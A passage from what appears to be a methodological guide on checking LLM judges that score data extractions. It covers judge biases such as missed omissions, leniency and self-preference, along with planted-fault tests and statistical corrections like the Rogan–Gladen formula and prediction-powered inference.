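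The acceptance rates are still useful for finding weak spots. The journalists did not accept 3.87% of completeness scores and 0.52% of factual accuracy scores. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate for completeness was the lowest of any, at 91.22%. This fits the evidence that judges are worse at noticing omissions than at checking what is there.

A fairer test would have the journalists score the extractions before seeing the judge's scores. If that is too expensive, the researchers could secretly change some of the judge's scores by a point or two before showing them. If the journalists accepted most of the altered scores too, a high acceptance rate would be very weak evidence that the judge's scores are accurate.

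### Errors in the human data

Even independent human ratings contain mistakes, which can make a good judge look bad. Suppose a judge is perfect, 100 of 1,000 entries are wrong, and human raters mislabel 5% of entries. They will mark 45 correct entries as wrong and 5 wrong ones as correct. Of the 140 entries they mark as wrong, the judge rejects only the 95 that really are, so its specificity appears to be 0.68. Its sensitivity still appears to be 0.99. Specificity falls further because correct entries far outnumber wrong ones, so even a low rate of rating mistakes puts many correct entries among those marked wrong.

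A 5% error rate is not unusually high. In *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, Goh and Mueller (2025) found that the public extraction benchmarks they examined were all full of errors and inconsistencies. In a financial news benchmark, the reference answers included certain facts for some texts but omitted them for equivalent ones, and some fields were defined too vaguely to have a clear right answer. Two other benchmarks, one of personal data and one of lease contracts, contained plainly wrong values.

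Goh and Mueller found these errors using error-detection software sold by their employer, Cleanlab. They give examples but no error rates, so their article is good evidence that the faults exist but not of how common they are. Other researchers with no product to sell have found the same kind of problem, including Jones and colleagues in their curated database of molecules.

Cleanlab's repairs also show that a benchmark can have faults other than wrong labels. For the financial benchmark, Goh and Mueller removed five ambiguous or overlapping fields, such as "sector" and "designation", and merged two kinds of location into one. Scores on the repaired version are more trustworthy, but the task is also easier. Because frontier models helped with the checking, any mistake that both the models and the original annotators made could have survived.

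Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, measured how often human-entered reference values needed correcting. They used a small Llama model to extract 61 values per patient from German notes on prostate cancer treatment, and compared them with a research database that hospital staff had filled in. For ten patients, a medical physicist rechecked the database's values and had to change about 7.5% of them, most often the date of diagnosis or the date of an assessment of the patient's general fitness. The rate is approximate because the check covered only ten patients and one person made the final decision. However, these were routine records, which many teams will have as their reference.

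Missing values were a large part of the problem. Among 90 other patients, the model and the database disagreed on about 16.4% of values. Cases where the model supplied a value and the database had no specific one made up 6.8 percentage points of that. The researchers looked more closely at 24 patients for whom the database had no date for the first fitness assessment, and found the assessment in the notes of 23.

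According to the study's own check, the database had missed a real date in 23 of the 24 cases, but the model gave the correct date in only 14 of them. Under the rule in *From archive to resource*, all 24 would count as false positives. Accepting the model's date whenever the reference is blank would put 10 wrong dates into the database.

### When the judge and the reference disagree

When the judge and the reference disagree, someone has to go back to the document, because neither can settle the disagreement. Suppose the Larkfield reference record gives the date of discovery as 12 March. The extractor returns 14 March, and a judge that reads the report accepts it. A reviewer should see the report, the field's description and the two dates in random order, without being told which date came from the reference. Otherwise the reviewer may defer to whichever source they trust more.

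The reviewer's finding determines what happens to the reference and to the judge's score.

| What the document shows | Change to the reference | The judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The extracted value is right | correct it | right if it accepted |
| The reference value is right | none | right if it rejected |
| Neither is right | correct it | right if it rejected |
| Both are defensible | list both, or tighten the field's description | right if it accepted, unless the new description rules the value out |
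| The document doesn't settle it | mark as undecidable | leave out and count separately |

Dates often fall into the fourth row. Nachbar and colleagues found notes that gave a date only as "08/22". If the database needs a full date, someone has to choose a day, and two people may choose differently unless the schema has a rule. A rule is more useful here than an expert's decision on a single entry because it also applies to later entries.

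Reviewing only the disagreements creates a new bias. Suppose 75 of 1,000 reference values are wrong, and the judge's verdicts conflict with 50 of them. The reviewer corrects those 50. In the other 25, the judge and the reference make the same mistake, so nobody reviews them and they still count as successes for the judge. The corrected reference is more accurate, but it now favours this judge over any other. To estimate how many shared mistakes remain, the reviewer should also check a random sample of entries where the judge and the reference agree, as bin Javaid and colleagues did for their PET records.

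Every correction to the reference should apply to all the judges and extractors being compared. If a team corrects the reference while examining one extractor's apparent errors and doesn't rescore the others, that extractor will seem to have improved even though only the reference changed.

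## Systematic errors that judges make on extractions

Judges make some kinds of mistakes more often than others. A judge may reject almost every altered number and still pass most records with a missing fact, and an overall agreement rate won't show the difference. If a judge overlooks most omissions, its coverage score will be too high, and scoring more records will make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

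### Missed omissions

In Fox and colleagues' experiments with clinical notes, simple judges did little better than guessing at detecting omissions, and they did worst when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The best of the simple designs scored 0.69 when no trace of the fact remained but only 0.53 when another section still stated it (guessing scores 0.50). A judge can miss an omission in a structured record in the same way if the investigating firm is null but a free-text summary mentions the firm, Corvane.

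The judge that Fox and colleagues' company runs in production scored 0.52. Its prompt said that omissions were not errors, but deleting that line didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised the share of omissions it caught from 13% to 26%, while the false alarm rate stayed at 12%.

Prompt wording made a much bigger difference in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), where models looked for missing steps in chains of reasoning. The models caught 31% of missing steps with a generic prompt and 79% with one that listed the types of error, and with either prompt they wrongly flagged 20% of the flawless chains. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they caught 90% but wrongly flagged half the flawless chains. A missing step may be easier to notice than a missing medical fact because the steps on either side of it no longer connect.

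Deleting a few entries from correct records will show whether a judge notices missing entries. The best remedy so far for a judge that overlooks them is to ask about each field separately, as the Larkfield rubric does, though this works less well for fields that take lists.

### Rare errors in good output

A judge that works well on a weak extractor can fail on a strong one. The best evidence comes from the reverse of extraction, where a model turns structured facts into sentences. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) gave six systems small knowledge graphs of one to seven facts, written as triples such as "Austria, language, Austrian German".

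Two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, answered three yes-or-no questions about each text's faithfulness: whether the graph supported every fact, whether the names and values were right, and whether the relations were right. For coverage, they answered one question per triple. One author then checked the texts that two of the systems had written for the same 110 graphs, and another author settled the disputed verdicts. The two systems were T5-large, an older, smaller model trained for this task, and Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large recent model.

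| Faithfulness, 110 texts per system | T5-large | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful texts, by hand count | 14 | 9 |
| DeepSeek: caught | 11 | 1 |
| DeepSeek: false alarms | 10 | 5 |
| DeepSeek: kappa | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| GLM: caught | 11 | 0 |
| GLM: false alarms | 3 | 2 |
| GLM: kappa | 0.75 | −0.03 |

Rarer errors tend to lower kappa, but they explain little of the drop here. If each judge had caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates for Nemotron as for T5, kappa would have been about 0.47 for DeepSeek and 0.71 for GLM.

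T5 and Nemotron made different kinds of errors. T5 garbled names and reversed relations. Of ten such errors, DeepSeek caught all of them and GLM caught eight. Nemotron's only errors were plausible details that the graph didn't contain. T5 also added a few of these, and the judges flagged only one of the twelve added details across both systems.

As a result, the judges exaggerated the difference between the systems. GLM flagged 14 of T5's texts and 2 of Nemotron's, so Nemotron looked seven times as reliable. The hand counts were 14 and 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GLM still agreed with the hand check on 90% of Nemotron's texts, because most of them were fine.

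The judges did much better on coverage. T5 left out at least one triple in 11 texts. DeepSeek identified 10 of these texts and GLM identified 9, and both named the same missing triples as the annotator. This supports checking for omissions against a list.

The faithfulness result probably applies to extraction too, since both tasks compare a list of facts with prose. The judges did catch some added details in the full dataset, such as "plays for" where the graph had only "club". An extractor can overstate in the same way by writing "spear-phishing email" when the report says only that someone phished a password. The coverage result applies less well, because these judges had to look for at most seven triples in a few sentences, whereas a judge of extractions may have to search a 200-page prospectus for each field.

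The hand check was small, and the second author could see the judges' explanations when settling disputes. Priyanka and colleagues also point out that errors missed by both the annotator and the judges are not counted, so the judges' true catch rates may be lower.

Lower agreement between judges is a warning sign that can be measured without human labels. Over the full dataset, the judges agreed less on the four stronger systems (kappas of 0.32 to 0.45) than on the two weaker ones (0.62 and 0.68). Rarer errors also lower these kappas, so the drop is a reason to check the judge again but doesn't prove that it has failed. The check should use the new extractor's own errors, which takes a lot of work when they are rare.

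### Credit for plausible or longer entries

Judges tend to accept information that fits the source even if it isn't in the source, and the missed details in the graph study are one example. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes another from a literature review, in which the researchers put deliberate errors into a table of data from ten publications and asked a model to check it.

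The model accepted nine of the ten wrong publication dates. It also missed a swap of two columns and a swap of rows, which together put wrong data in 40 cells. When the researchers pasted four random passages into the table, the model accepted three and cited page numbers for two of them, although the passages weren't on those pages. The test was small, and current models would probably do better. But it shows that a judge can cite a page without having found the passage there, which is another reason to ask for a quotation.

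Judges may also favour longer extractions. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judge models and found that three favoured longer responses. These were full answers to questions, so the effect on a date or an amount is probably small. The risk is greater for free-text fields, because an extractor can lengthen an entry by adding details.

A simple way to test a judge is to add unsupported details to a correct entry. In the Larkfield record, "phishing of a contractor" could become "phishing email to a contractor's work account". The report mentions neither an email nor a work account, so a judge that still accepts the entry is accepting details because they are plausible. Splitting long entries into separate claims and requiring a quotation for each can help. However, this requires more calls, and a strict judge may then reject legitimate inferences, such as the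 12 days between the intrusion and its discovery.

### Lenient and harsh judges

Two judges can detect the same things and still give very different scores. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well models remember users, 63.8% of one judge's wrong verdicts were too strict, while 76.6% of another's were too lenient.

Lederbauer, Betala and colleagues (2025) measured this on extractions in *LeMat-Synth*. Their system turns materials science papers into step-by-step synthesis procedures. They tested four models as extractors and had the same four judge the results. Experts scored 80 procedures from 36 papers, rating each from 1 to 5 on seven criteria.

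The table compares each judge with the experts. Agreement is an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the judge's scores match the experts' exactly and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Judge | Average difference from experts | Agreement, own extractions left out | Agreement, own extractions included | Its ranking of the extractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 | Claude, Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini |
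| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.45 | 0.17 | 0.18 | Claude, Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 | Claude, Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.57 | 0.07 | 0.07 | Claude, Qwen, Gemini, DeepSeek |
| Experts | | | | Claude, Gemini, Qwen, DeepSeek |

All the judges agreed poorly with the experts, and the margins of error are too wide to be sure which judge is best. Leaving out the scores that judges gave their own extractions doesn't change the order of the judges, but this doesn't show whether the extractors are ranked correctly.

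All four judges and the experts ranked Claude first among the extractors, even though the judges' average scores differed by about a point. This can happen because a judge that adds the same amount to every score, such as 0.57, doesn't change the gap between extractors.

A constant offset matters when a score has to exceed a threshold. Lederbauer and colleagues used DeepSeek to score their full dataset of 58,000 procedures and released those that scored above 3.25 and had more than one step as a high-quality subset. A procedure that the experts would rate 3.5 would get about 3.05 from DeepSeek and be excluded, but it would get about 4.07 from Gemini and meet the threshold.

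Judges' rankings become unreliable when their scoring offset differs between extractors. The experts put Gemini's extractions second, but three of the four judges put them last. The study therefore supports the judges' choice of the best extractor but not their ranking of the others.

Two records show why the judges' scores differed. One paper reported a crystal grown by the "floating-zone technique", but the extractor recorded the method as "flux growth". Gemini missed the error and gave the record 4.9, while DeepSeek gave it 2.5 and called the whole list of steps a hallucination. The other record was correct, but its scores ranged from 2.9 to 5.0. DeepSeek had deducted points for missing amounts that the paper never stated.

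Comparing the judge's scores with people's scores on a sample of records will reveal an offset, which is easy to correct by subtracting the average difference. Raising the threshold is a worse fix. An earlier version of the subset required a score above 4, but it still included records with one step or none. These had little to find fault with, and the judge had scored them highly. Requiring more than one step removed them.

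### Preference for a model's own output

A model may favour text that it wrote itself. In its review of earlier work, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) gives familiarity as one possible mechanism, since a model can predict its own phrasing more easily. But a judge can also score its own output higher because that output is better, and many experiments have not separated the two explanations.

LeMat-Synth is the only one of the experiments here that tests self-preference on extractions. Gemini gave its own extractions an average score of 4.80 and the other models' extractions 3.52, a gap of 1.28. The experts also rated Gemini's extractions higher, by about 0.84, so their ratings justify about two thirds of the apparent self-preference and leave an excess of 0.44. Claude and Qwen showed almost no gap in their raw scores, and DeepSeek scored its own extractions lower than the other models'.

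These figures are hard to reconcile with Gemini ranking its own extractions third. The gap and the ranking may come from different sets of records, so the 0.44 is only a rough estimate.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful recent experiment on whether judges favour their own answers. On questions the judge had got wrong, it chose between its own answer and a better one. It then chose again with its own answer replaced by another model's equally wrong answer. A judge that picks the wrong answer equally often in both cases is bad at those questions rather than biased towards itself.

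Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. On questions about a long passage, which are the closest to extraction, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers a 30% chance of being better and other models' wrong answers about 36%. But the bias was real in some cases, such as on general-knowledge questions, where Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being better and other models' wrong answers about 43%. Most of the models were small, and none was recent.

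Tests of self-preference in newer models give mixed results. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw gaps for ten models ranged from 1.09 points in favour of their own output to 0.90 points against it, and the apparent self-preference disappeared after controls. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the effect.

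Findings also conflict on whether judges favour models from their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were modestly more lenient towards these models, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's quality. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) made similar adjustments and found no effect in any of three families.

Self-preference is probably weaker for extraction than for essays or chat, because an entry like "48,200" has no style to recognize. It's still worth checking for when the judge's own model is one of the extractors, by testing whether the judge favors that model's records over the others' more than people do. Using a judge from a model family with no extractor in the comparison avoids most of the problem, though that judge may still make the same mistakes as the extractor.

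### Errors that the extractor and the judge share

If the extractor and the judge misread a document in the same way, the judge will approve the error, as it might with the 3,100 patients.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that language models often make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models on a set of four-option questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than that one, because their mistakes often matched its own.

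A panel of judges therefore adds less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This task is close to checking whether a source supports an entry. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people.

A panel of k judges is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, where r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single judge's was 71.8%.

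Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the apparent errors are defensible readings. Judges may share fewer errors on dates and amounts.

Direct evidence from extraction is more encouraging. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) turns sentences about who may see which data into formal rules. The judge was the same model as the extractor, yet it found 94.6% of 650 planted errors, missing about 35. When a second model was added as a judge, the two together missed only 4.

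However, the researchers planted those errors, and the extractor may have read the same sentences correctly. A judge can be good at finding planted errors and still miss the ones it would make itself. A better test is to measure how many of the extractor's real errors the judge catches. If it catches 90% of planted errors but only half of the real ones, that is probably because the judge and the extractor make the same mistakes, though the real errors may also be subtler.

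Checking is also a different task from extracting. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, a judge that saw the document and the extracted values proposed corrections, and its values matched the reference more often than the extractor's did. But the gain can be small. In *DTScribe* (2026), a system that builds models for reporting on digital twins (software copies of physical systems), a judge raised extraction accuracy by about 2% but nearly tripled the processing time.

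Using a judge from another company is sensible, but it may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers shared about as many errors as judges from the same provider. In up to 28% of its comparisons, the difference between two systems was significant when each judge's vote was counted as independent evidence, but not when the test allowed for shared errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of judge model.

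A more promising approach is to choose judges for each item. Li and colleagues trained models to predict when each judge would agree with experts, then used the predictions to pick and weight a jury for each item. On summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, these juries matched experts' rankings better than any single judge or fixed jury. The method requires many human labels for training, and it can't help where every available judge is wrong.

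Changing the judge's input, for example by adding the original PDF, may reduce these errors more than changing the model. Ordinary code can check dates and sums without repeating a model's misreading. People should also review some of the entries that every judge accepted.

### Verdicts that change between runs and wordings

A model can give different answers to the same prompt because its output is partly random. Fox and colleagues' simple judges gave the same verdict on the same note across three runs 93.2% of the time, but one judge's score for detecting omissions ranged from 0.53 to 0.65 across those runs. The pipeline that listed the facts first varied by only 0.03.

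Running the judge several times on the same 100 entries will show how often its verdicts change. If two extractors' scores differ by less than the judge's scores vary between runs, one run can't show which extractor is better. Rewording the criteria is also a necessary check, because verdicts can be steady from run to run and still depend on the wording.

Taking the majority verdict from several runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent error. Fox and colleagues ran the same judge eight times instead of once, and its score for detecting omissions rose by only about 0.04 on average. Setting the model to give the same answer every time doesn't correct consistent errors either. *DTScribe* warns that such settings can produce stable verdicts that don't match experts' judgments.

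### A test with planted faults

Anyone with a few dozen checked records can measure several of these weaknesses by making copies of each correct record, putting one known fault in each copy, and counting how many faults of each kind the judge catches. The table uses the Larkfield schema and invented results for 50 records.

| Fault | Example | Caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed digit | people affected: 42,800 instead of 48,200 | 47 |
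| Value in the wrong field | date of discovery: 28 March, the date Larkfield notified the regulator | 39 |
| Fact from another incident | people affected: 3,100 | 33 |
| Deleted entry | investigating firm: null | 21 |
| Plausible detail added | way in: phishing email to a contractor's work account | 12 |

The judge caught 152 of 250 errors, or 61%, but that total hides the fact that it is excellent at checking digits and misses most added details. The catch rates also need to be compared with how often the judge flags correct records. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice citations of outdated legal clauses. It counts a catch only if the judge names the right clause and reason, then subtracts the false-alarm rate on matching correct items. If the judge here also flags 3 of the 50 untouched records, subtracting that rate gives a score of 0.88 for changed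 digits (47/50 − 3/50) and 0.36 for deleted entries.

Fifty copies of each kind are enough to find a serious weakness but not to measure it precisely. A judge that catches 21 of 50 deletions could have a true detection rate between about 0.29 and 0.56.

The faults should resemble the extractor's real mistakes. For a document with many records, this often means moving a whole record rather than one value. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) studied models that copied data into nested JSON. In one experiment, 654 records had at least one misplaced field, and in 653 of them all the fields had moved together. Such a record is harder to catch because its values still fit each other. It's also best to choose faults that code can't find, which rules out swapping the dates of intrusion and discovery.

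A judge's apparent mistakes are worth reviewing before they are counted, because some can be mistakes in the test data. In the access-control study, several of the planted errors that the judge missed turned out not to be errors. The judge also flagged 15 of 58 supposedly correct rules of one type, and many of those flags seemed to point to real mistakes in the reference.

The main limitation is that people plant only the faults they think of. When reviewers find a real error that the judge accepted, they should add it to the test set, along with the correct version of the record for comparison.

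## Correcting a reported score for the judge's errors

Suppose an extractor fills in 10,000 entries from reports of data breaches, and a judge accepts 80% of them. The share that is actually correct may differ from 80%, because the judge rejects some correct entries, which lowers the score, and accepts some wrong ones, which raises it. These mistakes cancel out only if there happen to be equally many of each kind. If we know how often the judge makes each kind, we can calculate the true share from the accepted share.

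### The formula

Say the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 (it accepts 95% of correct entries) and a specificity of 0.60 (it rejects 60% of wrong ones). The entries it accepts are then 95% of the correct ones plus 40% of the wrong ones:

accepted share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

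If the judge accepts 80% of entries, the corrected score is 0.40 / 0.55, or 72.7%. To check this, take 10,000 entries, of which 7,273 are correct and 2,727 are wrong. The judge would accept about 6,909 of the correct entries and 1,091 of the wrong ones, which adds up to 8,000, or 80%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show that the direction of the bias depends on how good the extractor is. With the judge above, the accepted share is too high if fewer than 89% of the entries are correct and too low if more are. An extractor that was right 97% of the time would appear to be right 93% of the time.

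### How precise the corrected share is

Sensitivity and specificity come from a sample of entries that people have checked, so they are uncertain too. The corrected share is quite sensitive to the specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected share, with 80% accepted and sensitivity 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 66.7% |
| 0.60 | 72.7% |
| 0.70 | 76.9% |

If people check a random 200 of the 10,000 entries, they will find about 145 correct and 55 wrong. If the judge rejected 33 of those 55, its specificity is 0.60, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.72, which is wider than the range in the table.

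Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected share has a margin of error of about 8.1 percentage points. The 55 wrong entries account for 63% of the variance, although they are barely a quarter of the sample. The unchecked entries account for only 3%, so running the judge on another 10,000 would hardly help. (With an extractor that is right 95% of the time, sensitivity matters more, because a small error in it affects nearly every entry.)

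With 200 checks, the best split here would be about 91 wrong entries and 109 correct ones, but finding 91 wrong entries by random sampling would take about 334 checks.

A more serious problem is that the 8.1-point margin is wider than the 6.2 points we would get by ignoring the judge and reporting the share of the 200 items people checked that they found correct. The formula uses the human sample only to measure the judge's error rates and ignores what the sample shows directly about the extractor.

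The formula beats the same number of human labels only when the judge is very good. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, Lee and colleagues' condition requires both to be above about 0.85 when half the entries are correct, and above about 0.93 when 90% are. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

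*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result for newer models. Eight models judged one another's answers to exam questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and answering model. The formula needed fewer human labels than direct checking for only 6 pairs on a text benchmark, and for none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5 were right 84% of the time, yet the formula would have needed four times as many labels as direct checking. Judges of extractions may do better, since they can look up the answer in the source document.

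### Combining human labels with the judge's verdicts

A better method uses the human sample for both purposes. In the simplest version, people check some of the entries the judge accepted and some it rejected, then average the share correct in each group, weighted by the total number of entries the judge accepted and rejected.

Suppose people check 160 of the 8,000 accepted entries and find 138 correct (86.25%), then check 40 of the 2,000 rejected entries and find 7 correct (17.5%). The estimated share of all 10,000 entries that are correct is 0.8 × 86.25% + 0.2 × 17.5%, or 72.5%. This calculation doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

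*Inside-Out* (2025), a study of what language models know, similarly scaled up a human check. For one type of fact, a judge accepted 2,887 answers that did not match the reference word for word. People checked 135 of them and found 129 correct, so the study estimated that about 2,757 of the 2,887 were correct.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a more general method. It takes the share of all extractions that the judge accepted and subtracts the judge's average error on the sample that people checked. If the judge accepted 79.5% of that sample and people found 72% correct, the judge's share was 7.5 points too high, so its overall share of 80% becomes 72.5%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, giving those verdicts less weight if the judge is poor.

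The margins below are for the same extractor and judge, with 200 human checks each time.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±8.1 points |
| Human sample alone | ±6.2 points |
| PPI | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++, or checking accepted and rejected entries separately | ±4.9 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order holds generally among the judge-based methods in large samples. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the right weight and the separate check of accepted and rejected entries are both as precise as any method can be.

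They also compared the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes as the human sample. The formula's 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is useless for a share between 0 and 1. Those from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, but the judges were too weak to improve on the human votes alone. The human samples had roughly 41 to 49 votes, and a standard calculation from just those votes gives a width of about 0.23 to 0.26.

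*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a way to predict whether a judge will be worth using. If people check n of N entries, and r is the correlation between their verdicts and the judge's, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from n / (1 − r²(1 − n/N)) human labels alone. In the example, r² is about 0.375, so 200 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give about the same precision as 316 would alone. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with an r² below 0.2 too poor to use.

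Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system being compared. The labels have to come from a random sample, and the correction will be too small if anyone has used them to improve the judge's prompt.

The correction is needed even when the judge's agreement with people is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a kappa of 0.81, which most researchers would be happy with. Tests on its raw verdicts still found a difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%.

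With very few labels, another option is to estimate the true share and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within plausible limits. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) takes those limits from the human sample. Its method had up to 9% lower squared error than comparable methods, but also a small bias. That gain seems too small to justify the extra complexity for most extraction projects, although a version with separate error rates for different groups of items gained up to 30%.

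### SciLitBench

In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) used Lee and colleagues' formula to score extractions from 888 papers about automating literature reviews. They ran 22 open-weight models on six fields and scored four of the fields with code. One of these four was publication year, for which the best accuracy was 0.97. The other three take several labels, so the score was the overlap with the human labels (shared labels divided by all labels in either set). The best overlaps were 0.70 for the paper's domain, 0.61 for the stage of the review it automated and 0.37 for its computational approach.

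The remaining two fields, evaluation results and limitations, hold free text, so a judge scored them. It matched each extracted item with the human annotations and checked unmatched items against the paper. Zabaleta and Lin measured the judge's errors using 29,724 labelled judge decisions from 100 of the papers.

With 22 models, two fields, and both recall and precision, there were 88 estimates. Zabaleta and Lin called an estimate supported if it met three conditions:

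- The labelled decisions included both positive and negative cases.
- Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was above 0.10.
- The confidence interval was less than 0.50 wide.

Of the 88 estimates, 69 (78%) passed, 9 were unstable and 10 were unsupported. Publishing such rules is good practice, and few studies do anything similar, but these rules are lenient. A judge that barely passes the second condition magnifies any error in the accepted share tenfold, and an interval from 0.10 to 0.59 would pass the third. The intervals may also be too narrow, because their formula treats all decisions as independent, although the decisions came from only 100 papers. Resampling whole papers would allow for errors that cluster within a paper.

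The highest supported recall was 0.30 for evaluation results and 0.25 for limitations, so even the best model missed at least 70% of what the annotators had found. The highest precision was 0.92 and 0.82, respectively, but the models that reached it extracted little.

| Model | Field | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | evaluation results | 0.300 | 0.448 |
| gpt-oss 20B | evaluation results | 0.251 | 0.785 |
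| Llama 3 70B | evaluation results | 0.012 | 0.915 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | limitations | 0.248 | 0.169 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | limitations | 0.121 | 0.823 |

Llama 3 70B is an extreme case of a model that extracts little but accurately, with almost perfect precision on about 1% of the evidence. However, gpt-oss 20B combined fairly high precision with close to the best recall, so the trade-off between precision and recall on evaluation results is less stark than it appears from the maximum figures.

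The precision of 0.823 for limitations is suspicious because it belongs to one of the smallest models, and no other model's reported precision on that field is above 0.33. An unstable correction could produce such an outlier. The full results include 81 estimates, but only 69 of them are supported. The other 12 aren't marked, and none of the estimates have intervals, so small differences between models mean little.

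The low recall probably doesn't describe the best current models either. Zabaleta and Lin ran three commercial models, including GPT-5.4, but only on the four fields that code can score.

### When the correction fails

The formula works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the checked entries as on the entries being scored. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the entries from each of two extractors, with a sensitivity of 0.95 for both. If its specificity is 0.70 on one extractor's errors and 0.50 on the other's, the true shares of correct entries are 76.9% and 66.7%. Applying the same correction to both would give them the same score.

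In Priyanka and colleagues' experiment with knowledge graphs, the GLM judge caught most of T5's unfaithful texts but none of Nemotron's. Correcting Nemotron's score with the judge's error rates from T5 would give 101.7% faithful, when the hand count was 91.8%. A figure above 100% is clearly wrong, but a wrong correction that came out at 95% would look normal.

Correcting two systems' scores with the same judge error rates can even reverse their order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. The judge, Mistral Large, was poor at telling Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones and almost at chance on Gemma's.

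| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted shares, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave a much worse result than no correction, and nothing in its interval indicated a problem. PPI++ got the direction right but tripled the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

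Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 separately for each system, and not sharing a correction if the values clearly differ. This check rules out a shared correction in the biology case, but a shared correction can still mislead when the check is passed. On maths questions, the difference between the two values could have been zero, yet the shared correction produced a clear winner between two models that were practically tied.

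Error rates can also differ between fields and between dimensions. In *GRID* (2026), a system that extracts knowledge graphs from security reports, people agreed with the judge on 80.6% of its precision verdicts and 91.4% of its recall verdicts, so a single pair of error rates would be wrong for at least one of the two dimensions. A correction that pools the fields can be right for a whole batch but wrong for each field, and it will be wrong for later batches as a whole if their mix of errors is different.

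Updating the judge or the extractor can change the judge's error rates. When the judge changes, the old human labels are still valid, so the new judge only needs to be run on the same entries. When the extractor changes, people need to check a sample of its new output, because the old labels describe the old extractor's mistakes.

### Choosing a method

One advantage of the correction formula over PPI is that it still works if the share of correct entries changes, as long as the judge's error rates don't. Suppose people checked an old batch in which only half the entries were correct. The judge above would have accepted 67.5% of that batch, so PPI would estimate the judge's overstatement at 17.5 points. Subtracting this from the new batch's 80% gives 62.5%, while the formula gives the correct 72.7%.

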